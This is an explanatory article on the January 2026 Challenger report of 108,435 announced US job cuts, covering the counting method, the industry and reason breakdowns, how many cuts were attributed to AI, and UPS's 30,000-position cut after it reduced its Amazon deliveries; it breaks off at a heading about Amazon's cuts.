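# Which companies and industries drove the US job cuts announced in January 2026, and how many were tied to AI

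## What does the figure of 108,435 job cuts count?

Employers based in the United States announced plans to cut 108,435 jobs in January 2026, according to *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Reporters and economists call the firm's monthly tally the Challenger report. The total was more than double the 49,795 of January 2025 and the highest for any January since 2009, when the country was deep in recession and the count reached 241,749. The parcel carrier UPS planned to cut up to 30,000 jobs, and the online retailer and cloud-computing company Amazon announced about 16,000 cuts, which together make up 42% of the total. Challenger lists each cut under a single reason, and it listed 7,624 cuts, or 7%, under artificial intelligence (AI).

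January remains the largest month for job cuts in 2026. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total from January through November at 692,510, so January accounted for roughly 16% of it. That total is 41% below the same months of 2025, when the federal government was making large staff cuts. AI's share of the year's cuts had risen to 24% by the end of July, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026), so January's AI share now looks low.

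The figure of 108,435 is the number of job cuts employers said in January 2026 that they intended to make, not the number of people who lost their jobs that month. The Democratic National Committee confused the two in the headline of its press release, *Over 100,000 Americans Lost Their Jobs in January* (2026).

### How the firm compiles its count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Its tables of announced cuts go back to 1989. The firm discloses its method mostly in footnotes and asides in its monthly reports, and outside descriptions of that method differ. According to HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, the firm's researchers use sources such as public statements and government filings. The exchange operator CME Group (2026), in its economic calendar, defines the figure more narrowly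 as a count of corporate layoff announcements "based on mass layoff data from state departments of labor".

HR Dive's description fits January better. The figures of 30,000 for UPS and 16,000 for Amazon are company-wide totals from the employers' own announcements. State filings list dismissals site by site and would not add up to such round numbers.

The count also leaves out some job cuts that employers report to the states. Employers notified New Jersey of 1,980 job cuts in January 2026, according to state listings reviewed by the news site Patch, whose article the Democratic National Committee quoted. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 1,666 for the same state and month. For January 2025, the state listed 307 and the firm counted none. Differences in timing may explain part of the gap, and the firm may have listed some New Jersey cuts under another state. Still, because the count relies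 partly on public statements, it will include a well-known company's planned cuts more reliably than a small plant's closure.

The firm also doesn't seasonally adjust its figures. This matters in January because many companies settle their budgets late in the year and announce cuts early in the next. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said employers had set most of the January plans at the end of 2025. The 205% rise from December's 35,553 is therefore less informative than the comparison with earlier Januaries.

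### An announced cut and an actual layoff

An announced job cut is a position that an employer says it will eliminate. The employer can do this by dismissing workers for reasons other than their conduct (a layoff), paying them to leave (a buyout) or not replacing those who leave voluntarily (attrition). Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted under its January table that the total includes some people who accept early retirement or another incentive to leave. CME Group (2025) cautioned that announced cuts can even include vacant posts and hiring plans that an employer has dropped, and the employer may carry out the cuts immediately, later or never.

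When an employer announces a range, or a plan that runs for years, Challenger, Gray & Christmas "records the announced figure", according to a footnote in its July report. It therefore counted UPS's "up to 30,000" as 30,000 in the January total. In November 2026 the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so some of the jobs it plans to cut may exist for another four years. Blumenfeld cited the plan in describing that month's 16,807 cuts among consumer-products companies, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012.

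The firm does not appear to go back and correct a month when plans change. Its July report still showed 108,435 for January.

Three other measures record job losses at later stages. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give notice, usually 60 days ahead, of plant closings and mass layoffs. Employers send these WARN notices to the states, and websites such as LayoffTracker (2026) combine the states' records into one dataset. In the monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the government asks a sample of workplaces how many people they hired, how many quit and how many they laid off or discharged. A new unemployment claim is a person's application to a state for benefits after losing a job, and the federal government publishes the national number every week.

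Suppose a company announces in January that it will eliminate 1,000 positions by December. Over the year it leaves 200 posts empty as people quit, persuades 300 employees to retire early, dismisses 400 in the United States and dismisses 100 abroad. The Challenger report counts all 1,000 cuts in January. WARN notices cover at most the 400 American dismissals, and only at sites with enough dismissals to trigger the law. If the company is in the JOLTS sample, it reports those 400 as layoffs in the months when they happen and the early retirements under a different heading. Fewer than 400 people may file new unemployment claims, because some find work straight away or never apply.

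Announcements still carry information about later layoffs. Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) adjusted the firm's quarterly figures for the season, left out the pandemic and ran a Granger causality test, which asks whether past values of one series improve the forecast of another. The test rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that announcements do not help to predict JOLTS layoffs. The data ended before January 2026, however, and the chart of the two series showed no obvious lead. The result also gives no reason to expect the number of layoffs to match the 108,435 cuts announced.

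An unknown number of the 108,435 cuts were to jobs outside the United States, like the 100 dismissals abroad in the example, and no American labour statistic would register them. They are included because "U.S.-based" in the Challenger report describes the employer, not the job. Amazon's 16,000 cuts were a worldwide figure, and Challenger counted them in full. The total that the chemical maker Dow announced the same month was also worldwide.

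### Why Washington State shows 19,526 cuts

The firm also breaks its total down by state. It assigns each cut to "the location of the layoff or corporate headquarters as stated in announcement", according to another footnote. When a company gives one number for the whole business, the firm may count all the cuts in the state where the company is headquartered.

Washington, Amazon's home state, is the clearest case. Challenger, Gray & Christmas listed 19,526 cuts there in January 2026, up from 2,667 a year earlier. The Olympian, a newspaper in the state capital, reported that Amazon's announcement included 2,198 layoffs in Washington, plus 401 from closing its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go stores, for a total of 2,599. If the firm had counted only those, other Washington employers would have had to announce nearly 17,000 cuts that month, more than six times the state's total for the previous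 January.

It is much more likely that the firm counted all 16,000 Amazon cuts in Washington, which leaves 3,526 for all other employers. Replacing the 16,000 with the newspaper's figures would lower the state's total to between 5,700 and 6,100, depending on whether the 3,526 already includes the store closures. That is less than a third of the published total and would put Washington behind California, which had 8,286. Some of the Amazon jobs counted in Washington were presumably in other countries.

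Georgia's figure also reflects the location of a company's headquarters. The state went from 267 cuts in January 2025 to 31,415 a year later, and 30,000 of those came from UPS, which is based there. UPS's cuts concern a delivery network that covers the whole country, and without them Georgia would have had 1,415. Georgia and Washington together make up 47% of the national count, so any ranking of states for that month largely reflects where two companies have their head offices. The pattern recurred in November, when Ohio, home of Procter & Gamble, rose to first place with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year before.

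This doesn't change the national total, but it makes the state figures unreliable for judging how many people in a given state were about to lose work. Several local newspapers used them that way in February.

### One reason for each cut

The firm's table lists each job cut under one reason, though employers seldom have only one. The 14 reasons with entries in January add up to exactly 108,435, so no cut is counted twice. The coded reason is the category the firm picks, and the stated reason is the cause the employer gives. The two can differ when an announcement mentions several causes.

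Challenger, Gray & Christmas gave its fullest explanation of how it chooses a category for job cuts in its July 2026 report, published that August, which compared two announcements. The payments company Visa was cutting 7% of its staff in an efficiency push in which, it said, AI would reshape work. The firm filed those cuts under "Artificial Intelligence". Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions in utilization review, which checks whether treatment is necessary and covered, after it adopted software from the company Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so the firm filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses that category only when an employer gives new technology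 as the main reason and alludes to AI without directly tying the cuts to it.

A cut therefore counts as AI-related if the employer's words indicate that AI was the main reason for it. Visa's cuts count because of a statement about the future, while Montefiore's do not, even though software was already in place there. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count reflects the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what drove each cut.

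The firm uses some of its own judgement in assigning reasons to job cuts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that AI would eliminate jobs in the coming years, but Andy Challenger thought the company's January cut was due more to overhiring and removing layers of management. Dow cited both AI and automation. The firm listed no January cuts under technological updates, so it must have put Dow's under either AI or a reason unrelated to technology.

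A change in wording can move thousands of cuts from one line of the table to another. In the first half of 2025, the firm attributed some 20,000 cuts to technological updates and only 75 to AI. HR Dive reported that Andy Challenger suspected some AI cuts were being counted in the larger group. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported 10,375 AI cuts for the year and 20,219 for technological updates. By December the AI total had reached 54,836, while the total for technological updates had not changed. No cuts were attributed to technological updates in 2026 until those of the 12 Montefiore nurses. Ambiguous cases probably continued during that time, but employers had become more willing to name AI. In the firm's July 2026 report, Andy Challenger described their messaging as having "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it". Adding the 20,219 cuts to those explicitly attributed to AI would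 raise AI's share for 2025 from 4.5% to 6.2%.

### What it can mean to tie a cut to AI

Even a cut correctly listed under AI may have little to do with AI taking over someone's tasks. The most direct link is that AI already does the work. Showing this requires knowing which task it does, which tool is used, and whether the tool was in use before the people left. The union makes this kind of claim about 12 jobs at Montefiore, and the dispute over it shows how hard such claims are to settle, even for so few jobs.

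*Other automation*, such as a sorting machine or ordinary software that follows fixed rules, can do the work instead. Challenger, Gray & Christmas lists cuts attributed to it under a separate heading, "Technological Update (automation)". Its report *June Layoffs Cool to 45,849, Down 53% From May* (2026) gives 1,353 such cuts for the first half of 2026.

A company may also cut staff because *the savings pay for AI*. The employer wants to spend their salaries on data centres, chips or software, and doesn't need anything to replace the workers. Oracle cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 in connection with higher spending on AI, The Irish Times (2026) reported. Andy Challenger argued in a statement quoted by CBS News (2026) that the money for these jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI takes over the jobs themselves.

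In a similar case, a company *moves staff towards AI products*. It closes one team and hires for another, so its total headcount may hardly change. The chief executive of Autodesk, which makes design software, said the company cut 1,350 people, about 9% of its workforce, partly to shift resources and "accelerate investments" in AI (Fortune, 2025).

Finally, managers may *expect AI to save labour later* and cut jobs in advance. Peter Cappelli, who studies employment at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that, despite the headlines, many employers announcing cuts expect AI to cover the work but have not yet made it do so. "They're just hoping," he said. Visa's statement in July was also about the future.

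Any of these links except other automation can put a cut under the firm's AI heading. Fortune (2024) explained that the roughly 4,600 AI cuts the firm had counted by February 2024 already covered both tasks the technology had replaced and jobs companies had cut to free money for hiring people with AI experience. Andy Challenger considered even that number "certainly undercounting", because employers who mentioned AI drew weeks of headlines and preferred to keep quiet. The firm counted the 7,624 AI cuts of January 2026 in much the same way, so some may involve no work that AI has taken over, and cuts that do involve such work may be listed under restructuring or market conditions.

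## Which industries and reasons produced the rise?

Employers announced 58,640 more job cuts in January 2026 than in January 2025. Transportation, technology, health care and chemicals account for more than the whole increase. The other 26 industries that Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks together announced 3,202 fewer cuts than a year earlier.

| Industry | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
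|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transportation | 1,412 | 31,243 | +29,831 |
| Technology | 7,488 | 22,291 | +14,803 |
| Health care and health products | 2,876 | 17,107 | +14,231 |
| Chemicals | 1,724 | 4,701 | +2,977 |
| Everything else | 36,295 | 33,093 | −3,202 |
| **Total** | **49,795** | **108,435** | **+58,640** |

Transportation accounted for about half of the increase. Cuts in transportation, technology and health care rose by a combined 58,865, enough to account for the entire increase even without chemicals.

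Employers in transportation, technology and health care announced 70,641 cuts in January 2026, or 65% of the month's total. The bank BMO's *Labor Market Raining on the Growth Parade* (2026) gives the three industries' cuts as 29,800, 14,800 and 14,200, but those are the increases over January 2025. The full table from Challenger, Gray & Christmas shows cuts in 29 of 30 industries, with 29,458 cuts outside the top five. Wallace (2026), in *The job market was already ‘slim pickings’*, wrote for CNN that the announcements were limited to five industries, which is the number Challenger lists in its summary.

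The small net fall in "everything else" combines larger rises and falls. Retail cuts halved, from 6,419 to 3,193, and services cuts nearly halved, from 4,930 to 2,523, while aerospace and defence cuts rose from 82 to 2,751. Across the whole table, 16 industries announced more cuts than a year earlier and 13 announced fewer, so the rise involved many industries even though most of the jobs were in three.

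BMO also ranked industries by percentage change, which puts aerospace, non-profits, electronics, education and government near the top. Those percentages are large mainly because these industries had announced few cuts the year before (non-profits went from 54 to 948). Together the five added 6,274 cuts, about a tenth of the overall increase.

### The announcements behind the industry totals

In three of the four industries, Challenger, Gray & Christmas names the employer behind most of the cuts. In transportation it was UPS, which announced 30,000 cuts as it wound down its delivery work for Amazon. The rest of the industry announced 1,243. Amazon accounted for 16,000 of the cuts in technology, where other employers announced 6,291. In chemicals, most of the cuts were at Dow. Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* (2026) put Dow's plan at about 4,500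 positions, which leaves about 200 among all other chemical makers. The industry last announced more cuts in February 2016, when the merger of Dow Chemical and DuPont produced most of the 6,640.

The industry totals also depend on how the firm classifies each company. If it had counted Amazon's cuts under retail, technology cuts would have fallen from the previous January and retail cuts would have tripled to 19,193.

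The firm names no employer for the 17,107 health care cuts, but one or more Michigan employers probably made a large share of them. Cuts in Michigan rose from 2,923 in January 2025 to 19,714 a year later. Dow, which has its headquarters there, probably accounts for 4,500 of those. Even if every automotive cut in the country was also in Michigan, more than 12,500 would remain. Health care is the only industry with that many cuts apart from transportation and technology, which UPS and Amazon dominate. The firm itself does not connect the Michigan and health care figures.

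### The coded reasons

The table below compares the coded reasons for the January 2026 cuts with those in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *January 2025 Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Rise 28% to 49,795* (2025).

| Coded reason | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contract loss | 1,087 | 30,784 | +29,697 |
| Market and economic conditions | 8,159 | 28,392 | +20,233 |
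| Restructuring | 12,618 | 20,044 | +7,426 |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 16,123 | 12,738 | −3,385 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0 | 7,624 | +7,624 |
| Cost-cutting | 2,425 | 3,832 | +1,407 |
| Tariffs | 0 | 294 | +294 |
| No reason given | 6,810 | 0 | −6,810 |
| All other reasons | 2,573 | 4,727 | +2,154 |
| **Total** | **49,795** | **108,435** | **+58,640** |

Contract loss is normally a minor category. Employers gave it as the reason for 16,797 cuts in all of 2025, little more than half the 30,000 that UPS announced in January 2026. Wallace attributed most of January's 30,784 contract-loss cuts to UPS, which fits the table, since no other category has as many as 30,000 cuts. If all of the UPS cuts are in this category, other employers cut 784 jobs because of lost contracts, fewer than the 1,087 in January 2025.

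The firm probably counted Amazon's 16,000 cuts as restructuring. It doesn't say so, but it described Amazon as restructuring its layers of management. If it did count them that way, all other employers together account for only 4,044 restructuring cuts, about a third of the January 2025 figure.

Cuts attributed to market and economic conditions rose by more than 20,000, but the firm names no employer for them, so this increase is harder to interpret. Health care may account for a large part of the category, because Andy Challenger blamed that industry's cuts on inflation, high labour costs and lower payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. If all 17,107 health care cuts were in this category, they would make up 60% of it. Some could just as well be under closings or cost-cutting, so this inference is weaker than the ones about UPS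 and Amazon.

Cuts attributed to AI rose from zero to 7,624, accounting for 13% of the overall increase but only 7% of the total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Announced By US-Based Companies Surge 136% to 82,307* (2024) had recorded 381 AI cuts in January 2024. Dow, which cited AI and automation, probably accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure. In May 2026, AI was the leading reason for the third month in a row, with 38,579 cuts, or 40% of the month's total, as Blumenfeld reported.

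Part of the growth in cuts attributed to specific reasons may come from better information. In January 2025 employers gave no reason for 6,810 cuts, about one in seven, while in January 2026 the firm found a reason for every cut. Some of the unexplained 2025 cuts may have involved lost contracts, a weak economy or AI.

Tariffs accounted for only 294 cuts in January, after 7,908 in all of 2025. Each cut has only one coded reason, so the figure would miss cuts by a manufacturer that paid higher tariffs but told its staff that demand was weak. Other reasons included falling demand (2,172), the end of the federal tax credit for electric vehicles (1,100) and the knock-on effects of DOGE, the federal cost-cutting drive, on organisations that depend on federal money (826).

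### How much depends on UPS and Amazon

UPS and Amazon accounted for 46,000 of the cuts, or 42% of the total. Adding Dow raises the share to 47%, which Transport Topics rounded to "almost half". Without UPS and Amazon, 62,435 cuts remain.

That remainder is 25% above the 49,795 cuts announced in January 2025, compared with the published increase of 118%. The 25% figure understates the underlying increase because it excludes the two largest announcements of January 2026 but keeps the largest ones of January 2025.

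The firm didn't publish a list of employers for January 2025, but its industry table shows that technology had the most cuts (7,488), followed by retail (6,419). If the firm counts each employer under only one industry, the two largest announcements totaled at most 13,907 cuts, leaving at least 35,888 from all other employers. The increase among all other employers was therefore between 25% and 74%.

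The true figure was probably above the bottom of that range. Nebraska had 4,150 cuts in January 2025 and 13 the year before, which suggests at least one big announcement there. Excluding Nebraska's cuts alone would raise the increase to 37%. Wherever the true figure lies, health care accounts for more than half of the remaining rise, so the evidence for a wider increase in job cuts depends heavily on that one industry.

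Removing large announcements from only one year can make the comparison misleading. CBS News' *The job market is strong. So why did layoffs double in January?* (2024) reported that Citigroup had announced 20,000 job cuts, which probably make up most of the 23,238 cuts the firm listed for financial companies in January 2024. Without UPS and Amazon, January 2026 had 62,435 cuts, fewer than the 82,307 in January 2024 with Citigroup included. Removing only the largest announcement from each January leaves 78,435 cuts in 2026 and 62,307 in 2024. The 2026 figure is then 26% higher, close to the 32% difference between the published totals.

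### "Highest since 2009"

The headline is correct, since no January between 2009 and 2026 had a higher total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas used nearly the same words, also correctly, in *Jan ’23 Recession or Correction?* (2023), when the total was 102,943. January 2026 exceeded that by 5,492 cuts, or 5%. January 2024 had the second-highest January total since 2009 at the time.

| January | Announced cuts | Change from December | Industry with the most cuts |
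|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2023 | 102,943 | +136% | Technology, 41,829 (41%) |
| 2024 | 82,307 | +136% | Financial, 23,238 (28%) |
| 2025 | 49,795 | +28% | Technology, 7,488 (15%) |
| 2026 | 108,435 | +205% | Transportation, 31,243 (29%) |

January 2025 is the exception among these four. Andy Challenger called it "relatively quiet" at the time, so much of the 118% increase comes from the low starting point. Large cuts by a few employers are not new either. In January 2023, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce each planned to lay off thousands of people, according to The Hill's *Over 100K job cuts announced in January*. That month's cuts were more concentrated in a single industry than those in January 2026.

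Employers announced plans to hire 5,306 people in January 2026, compared with 32,764 in January 2023. The 2026 figure was the lowest for any January since the firm began tracking hiring plans in 2009, but it was only 70 below the 5,376 announced in January 2024.

Employers announced 241,749 job cuts in January 2009, far more than in January 2026. The unemployment rate rose from 7.2% to 7.6% that month, and the economy had lost 3.6 million jobs since December 2007, according to *Jobs Picture, February 6th, 2009* (2009) from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group. In December 2025 the unemployment rate was 4.4%, and BMO had been raising its forecast for economic growth almost every week.

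Job cuts continued after January 2009, reaching 578,510 for the first quarter. But in February 2026 the monthly total fell 55%, to 48,307, and transportation cuts fell from 31,243 to 459, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) lists 60,620 cuts for March, which brings the first-quarter total to 217,362. That is lower than the first quarter of 2023, 2024 or 2025, but about 5% above the average first quarter since 1989.

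## Why did UPS plan to remove up to 30,000 positions?

UPS planned the cuts mainly because it had chosen to carry about half as many parcels for Amazon, its largest customer, and so needed fewer drivers and package handlers. It was also closing buildings and sending more of its remaining parcels through automated ones. UPS gives a single total for the job cuts from all these changes.

Brian Dykes, UPS's chief financial officer, expected to remove the positions through attrition and a voluntary buyout, without layoffs, according to PortCalls' *UPS to slash 30,000 jobs, shut down 24 facilities in 2026*. These positions, which UPS expected people to leave voluntarily, made up 28% of the job cuts announced in January.

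### The announcement of 27 January 2026

Dykes presented the plan on UPS's quarterly earnings call, sorting the savings by type of cost. For variable costs, which rise and fall with the number of parcels, UPS expected its operational staff to work about 25 million fewer hours. For semi-variable costs, which adjust more slowly, Dykes said, "We expect to reduce operational positions by up to 30,000," as quoted in CBS News' *UPS to slash workforce by up to 30,000 jobs this year*. To lower fixed costs, UPS would close 24 buildings in the first half of the year and perhaps more later.

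UPS aimed to save $3 billion in 2026, after saving $3.5 billion in 2025. UPS's operational workforce includes drivers and package handlers, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS to Cut Another 30,000 Jobs in Sweeping Cost-Savings Push* (2026). Supply Chain Dive reported that UPS did not say how many drivers it expected to take the buyout, so the split of the 30,000 between buyouts and attrition was not publicly known in January.

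### How UPS wound down its Amazon deliveries

Amazon brought in more than a tenth of UPS's revenue at the start of 2025, but it had also built its own delivery network. Dykes told Fortune (2025) that Amazon had placed its warehouses for short trips to the customer's door, while UPS had designed its network for long distances and complicated shipments. UPS described the Amazon business as "extraordinarily dilutive", meaning it lowered the company's profit margin.

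FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing* reports that UPS lost money on parcels sent from Amazon's own warehouses, but not on customers' returns or parcels sent by independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace. The unprofitable parcels made up about 60% of UPS's Amazon business.

In January 2025, UPS announced an agreement with Amazon to cut its Amazon delivery volume by more than half by June 2026. Chief executive Carol Tomé called the decision "taking control of our destiny" (Ivanova, 2025, *UPS ditched Amazon to be more profitable*, Fortune).

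Amazon's average daily volume at UPS fell 13% in the first half of 2025, and managers expected it to be 30% lower than a year earlier in both the third and fourth quarters, according to FreightWaves' *UPS posts tepid results amid tariff, restructuring challenges*. UPS shed about 1 million Amazon pieces a day over the whole of 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to shed another million a day.

By July 2026, UPS had finished cutting its Amazon volume. Tomé told investors that the company had removed about 2 million Amazon pieces a day over 18 months, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 United Parcel Service Inc Earnings Call* (2026). If that was about half of the original volume, UPS still carries somewhat under 2 million a day.

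### Whether "contract loss" is the right label

UPS planned the cuts because it had decided to give up the Amazon parcels that lost money and keep the rest. Challenger, Gray & Christmas described UPS as severing ties with Amazon, and almost certainly filed the 30,000 cuts under contract loss. Both descriptions are misleading, because Amazon remained a customer and UPS chose to reduce the work.

UPS's remaining business with Amazon is large. Amazon provided 8.8% of UPS's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 9.0% in the second, or about $2 billion of that second quarter's $22.8 billion, according to Call Sheet (2026), a newsletter on earnings calls. Amazon's share of revenue has fallen much less than its volume, as one would expect if UPS gave up the lowest-priced parcels. UPS (2026) also said in its January earnings release that it had "elected to serve" some additional volume from its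 largest customer.

Contract loss is still a defensible label. Of the reasons in the Challenger table, it probably best describes work that ends because a company does less for a customer. The parcels did disappear, along with the work of sorting and delivering them. Dykes attributed most of the 3.5% fall in UPS's American ground volume in the second quarter of 2026 to the Amazon wind-down.

Other changes besides the wind-down reduced the number of people UPS needed. The company was dropping low-priced Chinese e-commerce parcels, FreightWaves reported. Under a new agreement, it had also begun handing some packages from Ground Saver, its economy service, to the US Postal Service for the last stage of delivery, which leaves UPS drivers with fewer stops even when UPS keeps the customer.

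The firm's 2025 figures suggest that it did not always classify the wind-down as a lost contract. UPS announced 20,000 job cuts in April 2025 and tied them to the same loss of Amazon volume. That is more than all the cuts the firm attributed to lost contracts across all employers that year, so if the firm counted all 20,000, it must have listed at least some of them under another reason.

The firm could have filed the UPS cuts under restructuring, since UPS calls the programme "Network Reconfiguration". Restructuring would then have accounted for 50,044 cuts, or 46% of the month's total, and contract loss for almost none. The sharp rise in contract loss therefore reflects one company's decision and how the firm classified it.

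### What 25 million hours can reveal about the jobs

Dividing 25 million hours by 30,000 positions gives about 833 hours each, or 16 hours a week. That is 40% of a full-time job, which is 2,080 hours a year at 40 hours a week.

One explanation is that many of the positions were part-time. Dykes told Fortune that most of the previous year's operational cuts fell on part-time roles. Another explanation is that the positions would end partway through the year. A full-time job that ends in early August also saves about 833 hours by the end of December.

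Both probably apply. UPS later accepted 7,500 full-time drivers for the buyout, and most left in April. If all of them left at the end of April and would otherwise have worked 40 hours a week, their departure would save about 10.5 million hours in 2026. The other 22,500 positions would then account for the remaining 14.5 million hours, or about 640 each. That is roughly 12 hours a week over a full year, or more hours a week over part of the year.

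The calculation can't show how many of the jobs were part-time, because the 25 million hours may not all come from the removed positions. Dykes listed the hours and the positions under separate costs. UPS can also reduce hours by shortening shifts or cutting overtime for people who stay, and positions it removed late in 2025 lower the hours worked in 2026. "Up to 30,000" is also a maximum. If UPS removed only 20,000 positions, the same 25 million hours would average 1,250 per position.

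The figure suggests that 30,000 UPS positions represented far less paid work than 30,000 full-time jobs. The Challenger report counts each UPS position the same as one Amazon corporate job.

### How many of the jobs automation removed

Before UPS agreed to carry fewer parcels for Amazon, it was already automating its network and merging sorting operations under a programme called Network of the Future. It then expanded the programme into Network Reconfiguration in response to the planned fall in Amazon volume. In its January release, UPS reports the positions and buildings cut in 2025 as results of the combined effort but gives no separate figure for automation.

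Tomé said in April 2025 that more automation would "lessen our dependency on labor". Nando Cesarone, who ran the American business, told investors that UPS would eventually automate about 400 facilities, partly or fully. Ivanova reported that UPS was also considering robots to load and unload trailers and to apply labels.

The share of UPS's US volume passing through automated buildings rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 64% a year later. It reached 68.5% by the end of June 2026, according to Distribution Strategy's *UPS Completes Amazon Pullback, Turns Focus to Higher-Value B2B Freight* (2026). Tomé said handling a package in those buildings cost about 28% less than in traditional ones.

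Moving 4.5% of packages into buildings that are 28% cheaper lowers average handling costs by about 1.3%. If staffing fell in line with costs across the roughly 350,000 UPS workers the Teamsters union represented in 2025, the shift would remove about 4,400 jobs in a year. This rough estimate could be too high, because it includes drivers, whose work sorting machines do not do, or too low, because machines may replace more labour than the fall in total cost implies. It is consistent with Fortune's report that UPS had eliminated "thousands of positions" as it consolidated operations and automated tasks, though Fortune did not separate the two causes either.

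Lower volume doesn't explain all of the cuts. In the second quarter of 2026, UPS handled 3.3% fewer packages a day in the United States than a year earlier. A proportional cut would have removed between 11,000 and 12,000 of those 350,000 jobs, but UPS reported nearly 30,000 fewer operational positions. Automation and the handover to the Postal Service may account for part of the difference. Closing buildings may too, because two half-full buildings need more staff than one full one. UPS also had more staff than it wanted in the spring of 2025, when fewer people left than it had expected, according to AllMind's *UPS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Some of the later fall in positions was therefore a delayed response to volume UPS had already lost.

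AI's role is even harder to estimate. Tomé said in July 2026 that UPS had fitted all its American delivery facilities and vans with sensors that read radio tags on packages, which would eliminate "hundreds of millions of manual scans every year". AI uses the resulting data to plan routes and predict delays. The time saved on scanning is probably small. Eliminating 500 million scans, at an assumed three seconds each, would save about 417,000 hours, less than 2% of the 25 million hours. Better routes could save more, but UPS has not said how many jobs, if any, they would eliminate.

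The January table does not include automation at UPS. By the rough estimate above, most of the 30,000 positions would belong under another heading anyway. A few thousand cuts due to automation would still be a large number compared with the 7,624 attributed to AI, but they would not count as AI cuts.

### The cuts of 2025 and the union's response

UPS cut far more jobs and closed more buildings in 2025 than it had first planned. In April 2025 it announced 20,000 job cuts and the closure of 73 buildings. By the end of September it had removed about 34,000 operational positions and stopped daily operations at 93 buildings. In January 2026 it reported that it had cut 48,000 positions in 2025, with the number of buildings unchanged at 93.

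The later figure of 48,000 includes a reduction of 15,000 seasonal positions, the temporary jobs that UPS fills for the holidays. Without that reduction, the total is 33,000, close to the September figure of 34,000. The rise therefore probably doesn't mean that another 14,000 people left in the last three months of the year.

Some earlier reports used the figure 48,000 for a different set of job cuts. In October 2025, an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando (2025) described "approximately 48,000 job cuts", combining the 34,000 operational positions with 14,000 others, mostly in management. UPS counted those management cuts under a separate programme, so the 48,000 it reported in January does not include them.

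The Teamsters objected to the first plan. Sean O'Brien, the union's president, said in April 2025 that the union would not stand in the way of cuts to corporate management. But if UPS broke its 2023 contract with the Teamsters or went after the union's well-paid jobs, he said, the company would be "in for a hell of a fight".

The union's position may partly explain why UPS relied on voluntary departures. UPS offered its full-time drivers a first buyout in summer 2025, after attrition had fallen short. Supply Chain Dive reported that about 90% of the drivers who accepted left on 31 August and that the programme cost $175 million. UPS did not disclose how many drivers that was.

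### What UPS reported later in 2026

The second buyout, the Driver Choice Program, attracted more drivers than UPS wanted. The company accepted 7,500, and 77% of them were due to leave in April, according to MarketBeat. In its July earnings release, UPS (2026) put the cost at $1.1 billion, or about $147,000 per driver. Mainly because of this cost, the US business made a profit of only $16 million that quarter, compared with $1.19 billion excluding such one-off charges.

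If UPS removed the full 30,000 positions, the buyout covered a quarter of them. Attrition would have had to supply most of the rest.

| | Result for 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Reported in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon pieces shed per day | About 1 million | Another 1 million | About 2 million since early 2025 |
| Operational positions cut | About 48,000, including 15,000 seasonal | Up to 30,000 | Nearly 30,000 fewer than in the first half of 2025 |
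| Buildings closed | 93 | 24 in the first half | 45 in the first half |
| Savings | $3.5 billion | $3 billion | $1.2 billion in the first half |

UPS closed almost twice as many buildings in the first half of the year as it had announced, and it planned several more closures by December. It also appears to have reached its target for position cuts by the middle of the year. However, Dykes measured the fall of nearly 30,000 positions against the first half of 2025, not January 2026, so it includes some positions that had gone before the January announcement, such as those of the drivers who left in August 2025.

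UPS may have meant the January target in the same way. In April, Dykes reported that UPS had nearly 25,000 fewer operational positions than a year earlier and was on track for 30,000. If the whole reduction dated from January, attrition alone would have had to remove almost 25,000 people in three months, because most of the drivers who took buyouts had not yet left when the quarter ended. UPS more likely eliminated many of the positions in 2025. In that case, Challenger, Gray & Christmas may have counted some of them twice, in 2025 and again in January 2026.

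UPS gave its total headcount as about 490,000 in January 2026 and about 460,000 in July. The drop matches the size of the planned cut, but it probably happened before the plan began, so it isn't evidence that UPS made the cuts. The 490,000 came from the annual report for 2024, as PortCalls noted, and UPS printed it beside that year's revenue. The 460,000 appears beside the revenue for 2025, so it probably dates from the end of that year. *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue* (Yamanouchi, 2026) still gave the figure as about 460,000 in late October.

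UPS had more than 540,000 employees five years ago, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026), and has about 80,000 fewer now.

Revenue has begun to grow again, rising 6.7% to nearly $22.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. UPS carried fewer packages, but revenue rose because it charged more for each one. Net income fell 11.3%, to about $1.2 billion. Tomé said the company was entering the holidays "with the most automated and efficient network in our history".

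UPS still set out to hire 100,000 temporary workers in the United States for the season to handle about 4 million more pieces a day, according to Estrada (2026), in *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter*.

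## Why did Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs?

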